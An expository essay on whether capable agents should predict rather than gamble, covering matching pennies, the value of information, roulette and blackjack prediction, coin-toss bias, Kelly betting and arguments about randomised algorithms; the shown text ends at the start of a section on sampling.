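# Prediction and luck: should intelligent agents avoid games of chance?

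## The argument against relying on luck

A game of chance is a situation whose outcome depends on something the agent cannot predict when it must choose. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person or a chess program. Roulette is the standard example of a game of chance, but a farmer who sows before knowing the weather is also playing one, as is a goalkeeper who has to dive before the ball leaves the kicker's foot. Decision theory studies problems like the farmer's, which involve only one agent, while game theory studies problems like the goalkeeper's, where the result also depends on another agent's choice.

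A capable agent should generally not leave to luck what it could predict. An agent that could work out where the roulette ball will land has no reason to bet blindly, and one that could outthink its opponent seems to have no reason to roll dice against them. How far this rule holds depends on what the agent has to predict and whether anyone is trying to stop it from doing so.

### Matching pennies

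In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. One of them, the guesser, wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the other player simply tosses the coin and shows whatever comes up. These are the guesser's winnings, or payoffs:

| | Coin-tosser shows heads | Coin-tosser shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Guesser shows tails | −1 | +1 |

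The coin-tosser's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

Edgar Allan Poe invented a guesser who is very good at reading people in *The Purloined Letter* (1844, according to the Edgar Allan Poe Society of Baltimore). A boy of about eight plays "even and odd", in which an opponent hides some marbles in a closed hand and the boy guesses whether the number is even or odd. He first judges how clever the opponent is. A simpleton who won with an even number will switch to odd next time, so the boy guesses odd. A slightly cleverer opponent will think of switching, decide that this is too obvious and stay with even, so the boy guesses even. He wins all the marbles in the school, and the other boys call him lucky. Eliaz and Rubinstein (2011), in *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle*, identify the game as matching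 pennies and note that every game-theoretic solution they know of gives each player a 50% chance of winning each round. So either the boy was lucky, or his opponents were not playing as the theory assumes.

To say more than that takes a few definitions. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, starts from a set of possible actions, a set of possible states of the world, and a number U(a, s), the utility, which measures how good the outcome is for the agent if it takes action a and the state is s. If the agent gives each state a probability p(s), the expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities, each weighted by the probability of the state:

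EU(a) = Σ p(s) · U(a, s), summing over all states s.

In a game, the opponent's move takes the place of the state. If the guesser thinks heads has a 60% chance, showing heads has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2, and showing tails has −0.2. (The payoffs serve as utilities here, which assumes that a player cares about nothing except the coins and values each one equally.)

A pure strategy fixes one definite action in each situation. "Always show heads" is a pure strategy, and so is "show the opposite of whatever the opponent showed last time", even if it looks unpredictable to the opponent. A mixed strategy picks among actions at random with chosen probabilities. The player who tosses a coin uses a mixed strategy, showing heads or tails with probability one half each.

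Let p be the probability that the coin-tosser shows heads and q the probability that the guesser does, with the two choices independent. Multiplying out the four cells of the table gives the guesser an average payoff of

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

With a fair coin, p is one half, the first bracket is zero, and the guesser's choice of q makes no difference. Poe's schoolboy would win no marbles, on average, from an opponent who tossed a coin. But the coin-tosser also can't take advantage of a predictable opponent. Against a guesser who shows heads every time, an attentive player would show tails and win 1 a round, while the coin-tosser would still average zero. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) notes that it is easy not to lose at this game but hard not to miss an opportunity to win.

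An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whichever sides the players choose, one of them is losing and would win by turning the coin over. Icard describes the same problem in a penalty kick. The goalkeeper expects the kicker to go right again, then suspects that the kicker expects this, then suspects that the kicker has thought of that too, and the reasoning never ends. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each side with probability one half.

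The value of a zero-sum game is the highest average payoff that the first player can guarantee, and that the second can stop them from exceeding, when both may randomise. In matching pennies it is 0. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, call the existence of this value the central theorem about two-player zero-sum games and stress that it holds even if each player knows the other's strategy.

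Knowing an opponent's mixed strategy means being able to predict the distribution, which is the probability of each action, but not the result of the random draw. It is better to predict the move, which is the action the opponent will actually take, including the result of any random draw. Suppose the opponent chooses by flipping a bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A guesser who predicts the distribution shows heads every round and wins 0.2 a round on average. A guesser who predicts the move wins 1 every round, and would do so even if the coin were fair.

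### Luck relative to a predictor

Poe's schoolboys called one boy's repeated wins luck because they could not see how he won, though for the boy himself there was little luck in it. In *Chance*, the French mathematician Poincaré (1908) extended this idea to a mind with unlimited power and complete knowledge of the laws of nature. Against such a being, he wrote, "we could play no game of chance", because we would always lose. He added that the point also applies to lesser minds, since what is chance for the ignorant is no longer chance for the learned.

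For example, suppose a bank accepts an even-money bet of 1 on the colour of each card dealt from a well-shuffled deck of 26 red and 26 black cards. A casual player who keeps no record of the cards already dealt has an even chance of winning each bet. Over the whole deck, this player will on average win 26 bets, lose 26 and make no profit.

A card counter at the same table keeps a tally and always bets on the colour with more cards left. If 40 cards have gone and 23 of them were red, three red cards and nine black ones remain, so black has a 75% chance and a bet on it gains half a stake on average. By the last card, the counter is certain of the colour. Over a full deck, the counter wins about 30 of the 52 bets on average and finishes about 8.1 stakes ahead. Somebody who had seen the order of the deck would win all 52. The cards and their order are the same in each case, and only the amount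 of luck differs.

Dreef (2005), in *Skill and Strategy in Games*, uses this comparison to measure skill. The measure involves a beginner, an optimal player, and a "fictive" player who knows in advance how the random elements will turn out but cannot change them. The learning effect is the gap between the beginner and the optimal player, and the random effect is the gap between the optimal player and the fictive player. A game's skill level is the learning effect divided by the sum of the two effects, so it runs from 0 for pure chance to 1 for pure skill. With the casual player as the beginner, the card game above scores 8.1 / (8.1 + 43.9), or about 0.16. Dreef wanted a single figure for each game because Dutch law requires a licence to run a game of chance, which it defines as a game whose players have no predominant influence on winning. A judge has to classify the game for all its players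 at once, whereas an agent deciding whether to bet needs to know only its own prospects.

Poincaré doubted his own definition of chance as a name for ignorance. The manager of a life insurance company does not know when each customer will die, yet the company pays reliable dividends by calculating with probabilities. If a doctor told the manager about the customers' prospects after they had signed their policies, the manager would know more, but the dividends would stay the same. Poincaré concluded that chance must be something more than ignorance. He was right that the averages do not depend on what anyone knows. But a prediction is useful only while there is still a choice to make, and in his example the policies have already been signed. Had the doctor called a week earlier, the manager could have refused some customers and charged others more, and the dividends would have changed considerably.

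The argument against gambling requires only that luck depend on the predictor, whatever chance ultimately is. Calude and Longo defend a view of this kind for the sciences in *Classical, Quantum and Biological Randomness as Relative Unpredictability*, where they define randomness as unpredictability with respect to an intended theory and measurement. A better theory or a finer instrument can then make a random event predictable, though the definition does not guarantee that a better theory or instrument exists.

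### The premises

The argument itself is short.

1. An outcome is luck for an agent only so far as the agent could not predict it.
2. An agent that predicts an outcome can choose at least as well as an agent that bets on it.
3. More capable agents predict more.
4. So, where prediction is feasible, a capable agent should predict and not gamble.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and the deck of cards illustrates it. The premise treats luck as a property of the agent's position rather than of the cards, so the agent may be able to do something about its luck.

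Premise 2 rests on the fact that a predictor can always ignore the prediction. The counter could ignore the tally and bet like the casual player, so having it cannot leave them with worse choices than before. Decision theorists study this as the value of information. The premise assumes that predicting takes no time, effort or money and that nobody behaves differently because of it. It also means only that the predictor *can* do as well as someone who doesn't predict. The "should" in the conclusion follows only if the gain from predicting outweighs the time, effort and money it takes.

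Premise 3 is a claim about the world, and the examples support it. The card counter predicts more than the casual player, and Poe's boy predicts more than his schoolfellows. But predicting more is not predicting everything, so the conclusion has to include the qualification "where prediction is feasible", which could exclude many cases.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches a similar-sounding conclusion about AI. He considers an ideally rational superintelligence with randomly selected desires and finds a bias towards choices that "leave less up to chance". This is a statistical claim about which acts a random desire would tend to favour. An agent whose desires favoured the riskier act would be perfectly rational to take it, so Gallow's result cannot replace any of the premises above.

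### Three claims in one

"Predict, don't gamble" can mean at least three different things, and people easily confuse them. Icard opens his paper with an example that helps distinguish them. A driver approaches a stop sign at an empty intersection and would like to drive straight through, but a patrol officer may be watching.

The driver could slow down and look for the patrol car. The claim is that an agent should not gamble on something it could find out. The officer is either there or not, and the driver just doesn't know which. This claim concerns a single agent and depends on premise 2, that after looking, the driver can choose at least as well as before.

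According to the argument against relying on luck, an agent should not randomise its own choices. Suppose the officer hides so well that looking is no use, and the driver tosses a coin to decide whether to stop. This argument too concerns a single agent, but it is not about finding things out, since the toss tells the driver nothing about the officer. Icard quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who found it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on a coin flip. He also quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who went further and held that every randomised method has a non-randomised alternative that does better with the same data but requires more thought. The argument relies on premise 1, because tossing a coin introduces luck into the driver's own next action. It also extends premise 2 to a driver who has only probabilities to go on. Such a driver should do at least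 as well by choosing the action with the best expected utility as by letting the coin decide.

So far the officer has been a fixed part of the drivers' environment. If the officer instead studies drivers' habits and picks hiding places accordingly, while the drivers study the officer, the advice becomes to predict an opponent instead of randomising. Decision theory for a lone agent no longer settles the matter. It becomes a question for game theory, because each side's best action depends on what the other expects. In Dreef's terms, the chance that a player faces is now internal, because an opponent's mixed strategy creates it, whereas the shuffle of a deck is external. Unlike a shuffle, an opponent may become harder to predict in response to a player who is trying to predict them.

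The claim about opponents has serious defenders. Icard names Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey, who argued in 1982 that a player should treat an opponent like any other uncertain part of the world, using everything known about them to estimate the probability of each move and then choosing the best reply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* article observes that in poker and chess, a player who foresees the opponent's best reaction does much better than one who merely assigns it a probability. *The Games of Matching Pennies and of Stone, Paper, Scissors* (Sakai, 2022) treats Poe's schoolboy, who won the marbles without playing safe, as a challenge to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their 1944 book set out game theory on the assumption that players put safety first, which Sakai calls debatable.

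This claim depends heavily on premise 3. Kadane and Larkey's method predicts the distribution of moves, which gives the guesser no advantage against a fair coin. To beat the coin-tosser, the guesser must predict the move itself. If the coin-tosser has private randomness, a random source whose results the opponent can neither see nor predict, being better at reading people does not help. The argument therefore holds against every opponent only if "more capable agents predict more" extends to the coin.

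## When finding out beats gambling

An agent should not gamble on something it could easily find out, such as whether a patrol officer is watching the stop sign. This is the least controversial part of the case against luck, and decision theorists can calculate how much finding out is worth. Suppose that driving straight through saves the driver one minute, that a fine would be as bad as losing 20 minutes, and that there is a 10% chance of an officer. If stopping counts as zero, driving through without looking has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 minutes, so a driver who can't look should stop. A driver who can look will stop if the officer is there and drive on otherwise, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 minutes. Looking is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 54 seconds.

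The general formula is the expected value of perfect information:

E[max over a of U(a, s)] − max over a of E[U(a, s)],

where E is the probability-weighted average over the states s. In the first term the agent learns the state and then picks the best action for it. In the second it has to pick one action and keep it, whatever the state turns out to be. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, describes the difference as the loss from having to decide before knowing the state. Health economists apply the same idea to imperfect evidence when they consider paying for another study, and subtract the study's cost at the end.

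The difference is never negative, because in every state the informed agent can still take the best blind action. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the same is true of imperfect information, such as a tip or a weather forecast. If e stands for each thing the agent might learn, then

Σ p(e) · max over a of E[U(a, s) | e] ≥ max over a of E[U(a, s)].

Ahmed and Salow explain this with taxes in *Don't Look Now*. A US government that wants the highest total net income could impose one tax regime on the whole country or pick the best regime for each state. Picking state by state can't do worse, since the government could still pick the same regime everywhere. Choosing after a tip is like choosing state by state. Skyrms adds in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain is positive if the information has any chance of changing the decision. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem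 in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024) finds another forerunner, a paper Hosiasson published in 1931, in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

### What Good's theorem assumes

The advice "Look before you leap, if looking is free" depends on several assumptions. Ahmed and Salow stress that looking is "free" only if it takes no time or money and doesn't mean missing other opportunities.

Finding out must also leave everything else unchanged. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but not after looking up who the villain is. The agent must also expect to use the information sensibly. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who learns correctly from every experiment and then chooses the worst available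 act, and an agent who expects to behave like that is better off without the information.

Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample is stranger. A clock has a single hand and 60 unmarked positions, and a glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring ones. The agent can bet on "odd" or "even", and either bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, a glance tells the agent only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the agent bets on "even" and loses. The agent would lose in the same way wherever the hand was, so it is better not to look.

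Ahmed and Salow argue that the agent can't escape the trick by anticipating it and betting the other way, because a glance too blurred to show the position is also too blurred to show exactly which three positions remain possible. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can work like this, but the dispute doesn't affect a gambler with a tipster, who knows for certain whether the tip is "heads" or "tails".

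The theorem also assumes that the agent has a definite probability for each state. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not carry over to agents whose beliefs are imprecise. Skyrms shows that it fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good the news of performing it would be. His counterexample involves someone who has predicted the agent's choice.

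In games, the assumption most likely to fail is that nobody else reacts. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that other people's responses can make acquiring information harmful. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give the example of games where moving first is an advantage and seeing the first player's move hurts the second. If two drivers are speeding towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and one visibly locks the steering wheel, the other has to give way. Locking the wheel would have been pointless if the first driver had known that the other couldn't see it. In roulette, predictions don't change where the ball lands, but casinos do react to them.

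### The price of a prediction

Suppose someone offers an even-money bet of 1 unit on a fair coin, and the bettor may choose the side. Betting blind is worth nothing on average. A predictor who is right with probability q, which is at least one half, will sell a forecast for c. A bettor who follows the forecast wins 1 with probability q and loses 1 with probability 1 − q, which comes to q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 before the fee. So the forecast is worth buying only if

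2q − 1 > c.

A predictor who is right 60% of the time is worth up to 0.2 units on a one-unit bet. If the predictor charges 0.25, the bettor should bet without the forecast or not bet at all. Even a perfect predictor is worth no more than 1 unit. But the value of a forecast grows with the stake, so the same 60% forecast would be worth up to 2 units on a 10-unit bet.

Gambling can also be right when the odds are already good. Suppose the coin is bent and lands heads 70% of the time, but the bet still pays even money. Betting on heads without a forecast is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A predictor who is right 60% of the time, whichever way the coin lands, is now useless. Even after a forecast of tails, the probability of heads is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 61%, so the bettor would still bet on heads. A predictor who is right 80% of the time could change the bettor's mind. Following that predictor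 is worth 0.6, which is 0.2 more than betting without a forecast.

Sometimes there isn't time to find out first. Suppose the 80% forecast is free but takes an hour, and there is an even chance that somebody else will take the bet in the meantime. Waiting is then worth 0.3 (half of 0.6), which is less than the 0.4 from betting at once. Waiting can be even worse for goalkeepers, because by the time they can see where a penalty is going, it may be too late to dive.

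### Roulette, blackjack and coin tosses

Roulette pays 35 to 1 on a single pocket out of 37, so a blind bet loses 2.7% of the stake on average. But casinos traditionally keep taking bets for some time after the ball starts moving, which gives players a chance to measure its speed. Poincaré used a similar wheel to illustrate chance, assuming that nobody could measure the initial push precisely enough to predict the result.

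Thorp (1998), in *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer*, recounts how he and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a device to do the measuring in 1960 and 1961. They bought a regulation roulette wheel for $1,500 and practised timing the ball until their typical error fell from about 0.03 seconds to 0.01. They had calculated that they could profit if their predictions had a standard deviation of 16 pockets or less, and they got it down to about 10, which gave them an expected gain of about 44% of the stake.

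The finished computer had twelve transistors and was the size of a cigarette pack. The wearer timed the wheel and the ball with toe switches, and a musical tone in the bettor's ear indicated which eighth of the wheel to bet on. The tone came with the last press of the switch, so the calculation took no betting time. In Las Vegas the pair often turned a few ten-cent chips into a pile, but the hair-thin wires to the earpiece kept breaking and they never bet seriously. The 44% figure therefore comes mainly from the laboratory, though Thorp says the casino results were consistent with it.

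Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, tested prediction again on a casino-grade wheel. Timing by hand, they picked the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins, which would give a profit of 18% of the money staked. With so few spins, random bets would do as well fairly often. They then used a camera mounted above the wheel to predict 700 spins. The ball landed in the predicted pocket significantly more often than chance would explain, and significantly less often in a pocket about a quarter of the wheel before it. Results for most other pockets looked random. Small and Tse conclude that prediction can beat the casino, but that the profit margin is slim and minor adjustments by the casino would reduce it.

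Casinos have long responded to players who find ways to predict the wheel. Small and Tse retell how an English mechanic named Jagger had six assistants log the results at Monte Carlo for five weeks in 1873 and found that each wheel favoured certain numbers. The management moved the wheels between tables, and when Jagger learned to recognise them, they rearranged the partitions between the pockets. Better-made wheels eliminated most such biases, but Thorp pointed out that their mechanical perfection makes the ball's path easier to predict.

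Thorp writes that the perfect countermeasure would be to forbid bets once the ball is moving, but he rarely saw a casino do it. Croupiers usually called "no more bets" a revolution or two before the ball dropped. In 1985 Nevada banned devices for predicting outcomes or keeping track of cards. London had no such law in 2004, when police arrested three gamblers who had won £1.3 million at the Ritz, apparently with a laser scanner and mobile phones. They had broken no law and kept the money.

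Beating blackjack requires no equipment. The dealer plays several hands before reshuffling, so the cards already dealt give information about those still to come, as in the game of red and black cards. UCI Libraries (2021) credit Thorp with proving mathematically that counting cards gives the player an edge. He tested his system successfully in Nevada in April 1961. A counter can bet more when the remaining cards are favourable and less when they aren't, without knowing which card comes next. Thorp and Shannon also discussed building a blackjack computer but dropped the idea because Thorp found it easier to count in his head.

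Even an ordinary coin toss is slightly predictable. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery argued in 2007 that a coin wobbles in the air, spends more time with its starting side up, and so should land that way about 51% of the time. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 350,757 filmed tosses by 48 people, using 44 kinds of coin. The coins landed on their starting side 50.8% of the time, while heads and tails came up equally often. Some people showed no bias, and the bias generally faded with practice. Nearly all the tossers were co-authors who knew the hypothesis, so cheating was possible in principle, but the result closely matches the 2007 prediction from physics.

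Bartoš and colleagues estimate that someone who knew a coin's starting side would gain about $19 on a thousand one-dollar bets. On comparable bets, a casino makes about $5 in six-deck blackjack against a player who uses the best strategy without counting cards, and $27 in roulette. In the formula above, 2q − 1 is about 0.02, so seeing the coin before the toss is worth up to two cents per dollar staked. Bartoš and colleagues recommend hiding the starting side when the stakes are high. Shannon built a machine that controlled whether a coin landed heads or tails by flipping it through a set number of turns.

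Chaos and quantum mechanics limit how accurate these predictions can get, even with better measurements, but none of these bettors needed certainty to make a profit.

### Bets against the better informed

A casino that takes late bets at roulette is betting against people who may know more than it does. Anyone who accepts a bet from a stranger may be in the same position. In *Bets and updating*, Rischel (2019) imagines someone who gives each of two presidential candidates a 50% chance of winning. A stranger offers to pay $20 if the first candidate wins, in return for $10 if the second does. At face value the bet is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = $5, but the stranger must have some reason for offering it.

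Suppose half of the strangers who might approach the bettor already know who will win and offer the bet only if it's the second candidate. The other half don't know and offer it regardless. The offer is then twice as likely if the second candidate is going to win, so receiving it should lower the first candidate's probability from one half to one third. The bet's expected value is now (1/3) × 20 − (2/3) × 10 = 0. If more than half of the strangers know the winner, the bettor should turn down the seemingly generous offer.

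This does not conflict with Good's theorem. The offer is a piece of free information, and the mistake would be to ignore it. Rischel suggests that a large bet is a stronger sign of inside knowledge than a small one. He also warns against overreacting, because someone who adopts a stranger's odds after the offer of a five-cent bet is hard to exploit by betting but very easy to fool. (It gets harder still if the stranger has predicted whether the bettor will accept.)

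Bookmakers worry constantly about losing to informed bettors but also want to know what those bettors think, as the writer Gwern explains in a comment on Rischel's essay. So they limit informed bettors to small bets, then adjust the odds in response. In effect, bookmakers pay for a forecast with small losses, which they earn back from everyone else.

### Avoiding luck is not avoiding risk

An agent that has found out everything it can may still face a long shot, and nothing said so far is a reason to turn it down. In *On expected utility, part 2*, Carlsmith compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten people on average, though it will almost certainly save nobody, and Carlsmith thinks it is the right choice.

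For those who find this cold, Carlsmith offers another argument. Imagine that the gamble succeeds if ball 1 is drawn from an urn of 100 numbered balls. Each of the 1,000 people would be just as well off if ball 2 saved them instead, since both balls are equally likely. So the rescuer could reassign people one at a time until each ball saves ten of them, and the gamble would be just as good as before. But now it saves ten people for certain, which is better than saving one. Or suppose that all 1,000 are drowning and the safe option saves one of them at random. Each person has a 0.1% chance of survival with the safe option and a 1% chance with the gamble, so they would all want the rescuer to gamble.

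Prediction would still help. A rescuer who could see the next ball in advance would gamble if it were ball 1 and save the single life otherwise, for an average of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99 lives. That is 0.99 more than the average of 10 from always gambling. A rescuer who played safe because the ball was hidden would save one life, nine fewer than the average from gambling. Carlsmith adds that someone who takes a good gamble should still try to reduce the chance of losing.

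The argument is weaker when the 1% is only a guess. One reader replied that in a real emergency it might be better to save the one life, because a small probability is easy to get wrong. And if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, the same reasoning favours a tiny chance of a large enough prize over any certain good, which Carlsmith calls a red flag.

The bias that Gallow found towards acts that leave less to chance has nothing to do with caution, though it might seem to favour playing safe. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each possible outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with one certain outcome scores 1, and an act with four equally likely outcomes scores 0.5. He assumes that how much the agent wants each outcome is an independent draw from the same bell curve. He also assumes that no two acts can lead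 to the same outcome, because the act itself is part of the outcome.

The expected utility of the four-outcome act is an average of four draws, so it tends to be middling, while that of the certain act depends on a single draw and is more often very good or very bad. If the agent has one certain act and two four-outcome acts, the certain act will be the best about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. The certain act will also be the worst about 40% of the time. In Gallow's own illustration, where three acts leave different amounts to chance, the figures are 38%, 33% and 29%. With only two acts, the bias disappears.

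One better reason to reduce risk is to avoid going broke. Suppose the bettor with the 60% forecast starts with 1 unit and stakes everything on each of ten even-money bets on a fair coin. The average result is 1.2^10, or about 6.2 units, but there is a 99.4% chance of ending up with nothing. Thorp and Shannon sized their bets by a rule that J. L. Kelly published in 1956, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Here it means staking 20% of the current total each time. The average result is lower, about 1.5 units, but the bettor can't go broke, and six wins and four losses turn 1 unit into 1.22. The rule still maximises expected utility, using a utility function in which losing everything is infinitely bad.

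Luck usually helps the weaker player in a contest, so the stronger player should usually want less of it. A player who has a 60% chance of winning each round, independently of the others, has a 68% chance of winning a best-of-five match and about a 98% chance of winning a best-of-101 match. So an agent that can outthink its opponent has reason to prefer a long match, even if it can't predict the luck in any one round.

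The weaker player would rather play a single round, and may be right to accept a lower average score in exchange for more risk. Suppose this player is two points behind with one round left. A safe play is certain to gain one point, which still loses the match. A wild play has a 20% chance of gaining three points and otherwise loses five. The wild play loses 3.4 points on average, but it wins the match one time in five.

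## Whether a lone agent ever gains by randomising

A player who is behind may be right to try a risky play, but that risk comes from the play itself. Tossing a coin to decide what to do adds luck that wasn't there before. Suppose the driver at the stop sign now can't look for the patrol officer. With the numbers used earlier, driving through is worth −1.1 minutes on average and stopping is worth 0. Letting a fair coin decide is worth −0.55, halfway between the two. A biased coin that comes up "drive" with probability q is worth −1.1q, which is highest when q is 0, so the driver does best by always stopping.

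The same reasoning works for any decision in which the agent has a probability for every state of the world. If it takes each action a with probability r(a), its expected utility is

Σ r(a) · EU(a), summing over all actions a.

The expected utility of a mixture is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the pure choices, which makes it linear in the mixing probabilities. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so some pure choice is always at least as good as the mixture. Icard calls this the Bayesian argument against randomisation, after the school of thought that represents all uncertainty with probabilities.

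Tossing a coin can tie with the best pure choice. If the chance of an officer were exactly 1 in 21, driving and stopping would both be worth zero, and so would tossing any coin to decide between them. But Zollman (2020) points out in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that coins don't even help to break a tie, because someone torn between two equally good options would then also have to choose among infinitely many equally good biased coins.

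The argument assumes that the agent has definite probabilities, can work out the best action instantly and without effort, and can carry out whatever plan it chooses, and that nobody reacts to the coin. Every serious argument for randomising depends on one of these assumptions being false.

### Guessing cards

Suppose a player has to guess the colour of a card from a deck that is 70% blue and 30% red, and the dealer reshuffles the whole deck after each guess. A player who guesses blue with probability q is right with probability

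0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

If 70% of the cards in a deck are blue, always guessing blue is right 70% of the time, while guessing blue at random 70% of the time, to match the deck, is right only 58% of the time.

People tend to match anyway. In one experiment of this kind, psychologists paid subjects a nickel for each correct prediction over a thousand trials, and the subjects still predicted the more common event only 76% of the time. Some may have been looking for a pattern, which would have been sensible if there had been one. Others may have disliked a strategy that was sure to be wrong 30% of the time.

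Always guessing blue is also better than mixing for a player who needs a perfect score. It gets ten cards in a row right about 2.8% of the time, compared with 0.4% for matching. Some of the cards will probably be red, but the player doesn't know which, so a random guess of red is unlikely to land on a red one.

### The combination lock

Programmers often find that a program works better after they add some randomness to it. *Worse Than Random* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reconciles this with the argument by explaining that randomness can help only if some part of the original program was doing worse than random.

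His example is a lock with 20 numbers and a four-number combination, which makes 160,000 possibilities. A program keeps entering 0-0-0-0 for as long as the lock stays shut. Entering random combinations would be better, and would open the lock after 160,000 tries on average. But it would repeat some combinations, so after 160,000 tries there would still be a 37% chance that the lock was shut. Working through the combinations in order takes about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000.

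0-0-0-0 is a bad second guess because the agent knows it has just failed. If the lock changed its combination every second, that knowledge would be useless, and repeating one guess, guessing at random and working in order would all be equally good. With a fixed combination, guessing at random beats repeating one guess because it makes better use of that knowledge, and working in order makes full use of it. Some dial locks open if each number is within 2 of the right one. Trying neighbouring numbers in order is then wasteful, and random guesses would usually do better. Going up in steps of five is better still, and with three numbers to find, it takes about 125 times fewer tries than going through every combination.

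Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who knows enough to see that a method is doing worse than random should be able to use the same knowledge to design a better method that isn't random. He applies this rule to a simulated brain that learns how common blue cards are. After seeing 70 blue cards and 30 red ones, it predicts blue with 90% probability because it overreacts to each card. Its programmer mixes in random cards until the prediction drops to 70%, and concludes that noise helps. But if the original cards had come in a repeating pattern of seven blue and three red, the random cards would have hidden that pattern, so it would have been better to fix the overreaction.

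Programs that search for a good design by making small changes sometimes get stuck on one that no small change improves. Restarting from a random point can then help a great deal. But programmers try to improve such a search by adjusting the formula that sets the probability of each change, rather than by looking for a purer source of randomness.

Yudkowsky allows two exceptions. Randomness can protect against an intelligent opponent, and it can take less effort than using everything one knows. The second exception applies widely, since few real problems are as easy to analyse as the lock.

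### The weighted majority dispute

In machine learning, randomising an algorithm sometimes gives it a provably better guarantee. Yudkowsky's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) examines one such case. Littlestone and Warmuth's algorithm combines the yes-or-no predictions of n experts, with no prior information about which experts are reliable. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round the algorithm adds up the weight behind each answer, predicts the answer with more weight, and then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

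Suppose the best expert makes m mistakes. That expert's weight ends at (1/2)^m, so the total weight can't be lower than this. Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, so halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes the total is at most n(3/4)^M. Therefore (1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M, which rearranges to

M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

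The randomised version predicts "yes" with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind "yes". If a share F of the weight is wrong in some round, the chance of a mistake is F, and the total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − F/2, which is at most e^(−F/2). Adding up F over all the rounds gives the expected number of mistakes, so if M now stands for that expected number, the final total is at most n·e^(−M/2). This gives

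M ≤ 1.39m + 2 ln n.

If the best of 16 experts makes 10 mistakes, the original algorithm makes at most 33, while the randomised version makes at most 19.4 on average.

Yudkowsky found this suspicious because the randomised version behaves like the people who match frequencies when guessing cards. If three quarters of the weight is on "yes", it still predicts "no" a quarter of the time. It learns nothing from this, because it receives the same results and updates the weights the same way whatever it predicts.

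Yudkowsky's explanation is that the bounds describe the worst case. For the original algorithm, the experts in that case split almost evenly every time the algorithm is wrong, and none of them is wrong when it is right. Only an adversary that knew the weights would produce this pattern. The randomised version has a better bound because the proof assumes that the adversary can't see the random numbers. If it could, the better guarantee would disappear. Yudkowsky therefore predicted that the original would do better on ordinary problems, as long as some of the experts were better than chance.

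He also pointed out that a lower upper bound doesn't prove that an algorithm makes fewer mistakes, because somebody might find a better bound for its rival. That is true in general, but here no bound for a deterministic algorithm can be as low as the randomised version's. Suppose there are two experts, one who always answers "yes" and one who always answers "no", and the truth is always the opposite of the deterministic algorithm's prediction. Any such algorithm makes 1,000 mistakes in 1,000 rounds, while the better expert makes at most 500. On the same sequence of answers, the randomised version makes at most about 695 mistakes on average.

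Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed about whether such sequences matter. Aaronson accepted that randomness never helps on average when the probabilities of the inputs are fixed, but programmers often don't know those probabilities. A sorting routine may end up in thousands of programs that its author will never see. If it worked well only for inputs with a particular distribution, nobody could tell from a single input whether it came from that distribution, and every program that used the routine would have the same problem. Yudkowsky thinks planning for the worst case usually means assuming a mind-reading opponent who doesn't exist.

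This is consistent with the averaging argument, which is about agents that have probabilities. An agent that trusts the weights as probabilities should go with the heavier vote. If an agent has no idea where its inputs come from, randomising gives it a guarantee that no deterministic method can match, but it makes some extra mistakes when the environment turns out to be harmless.

Complexity theorists are still asking a related question, whether randomness ever makes a hard problem feasible. They count a randomised program as a feasible solution if, on every input, it gives the right answer at least 99% of the time and takes a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Icard reports that most researchers now expect, but have not proved, that every problem with such a solution also has a feasible deterministic one.

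### Can understanding replace sampling?

Sampling is one of the most common uses of randomness in computing. To estimate an average, a program tries many random cases and averages the results. If Jaynes was right that every randomised method has a better alternative that takes more thought, someone who understands a system should be able to estimate its average behaviour without sampling.

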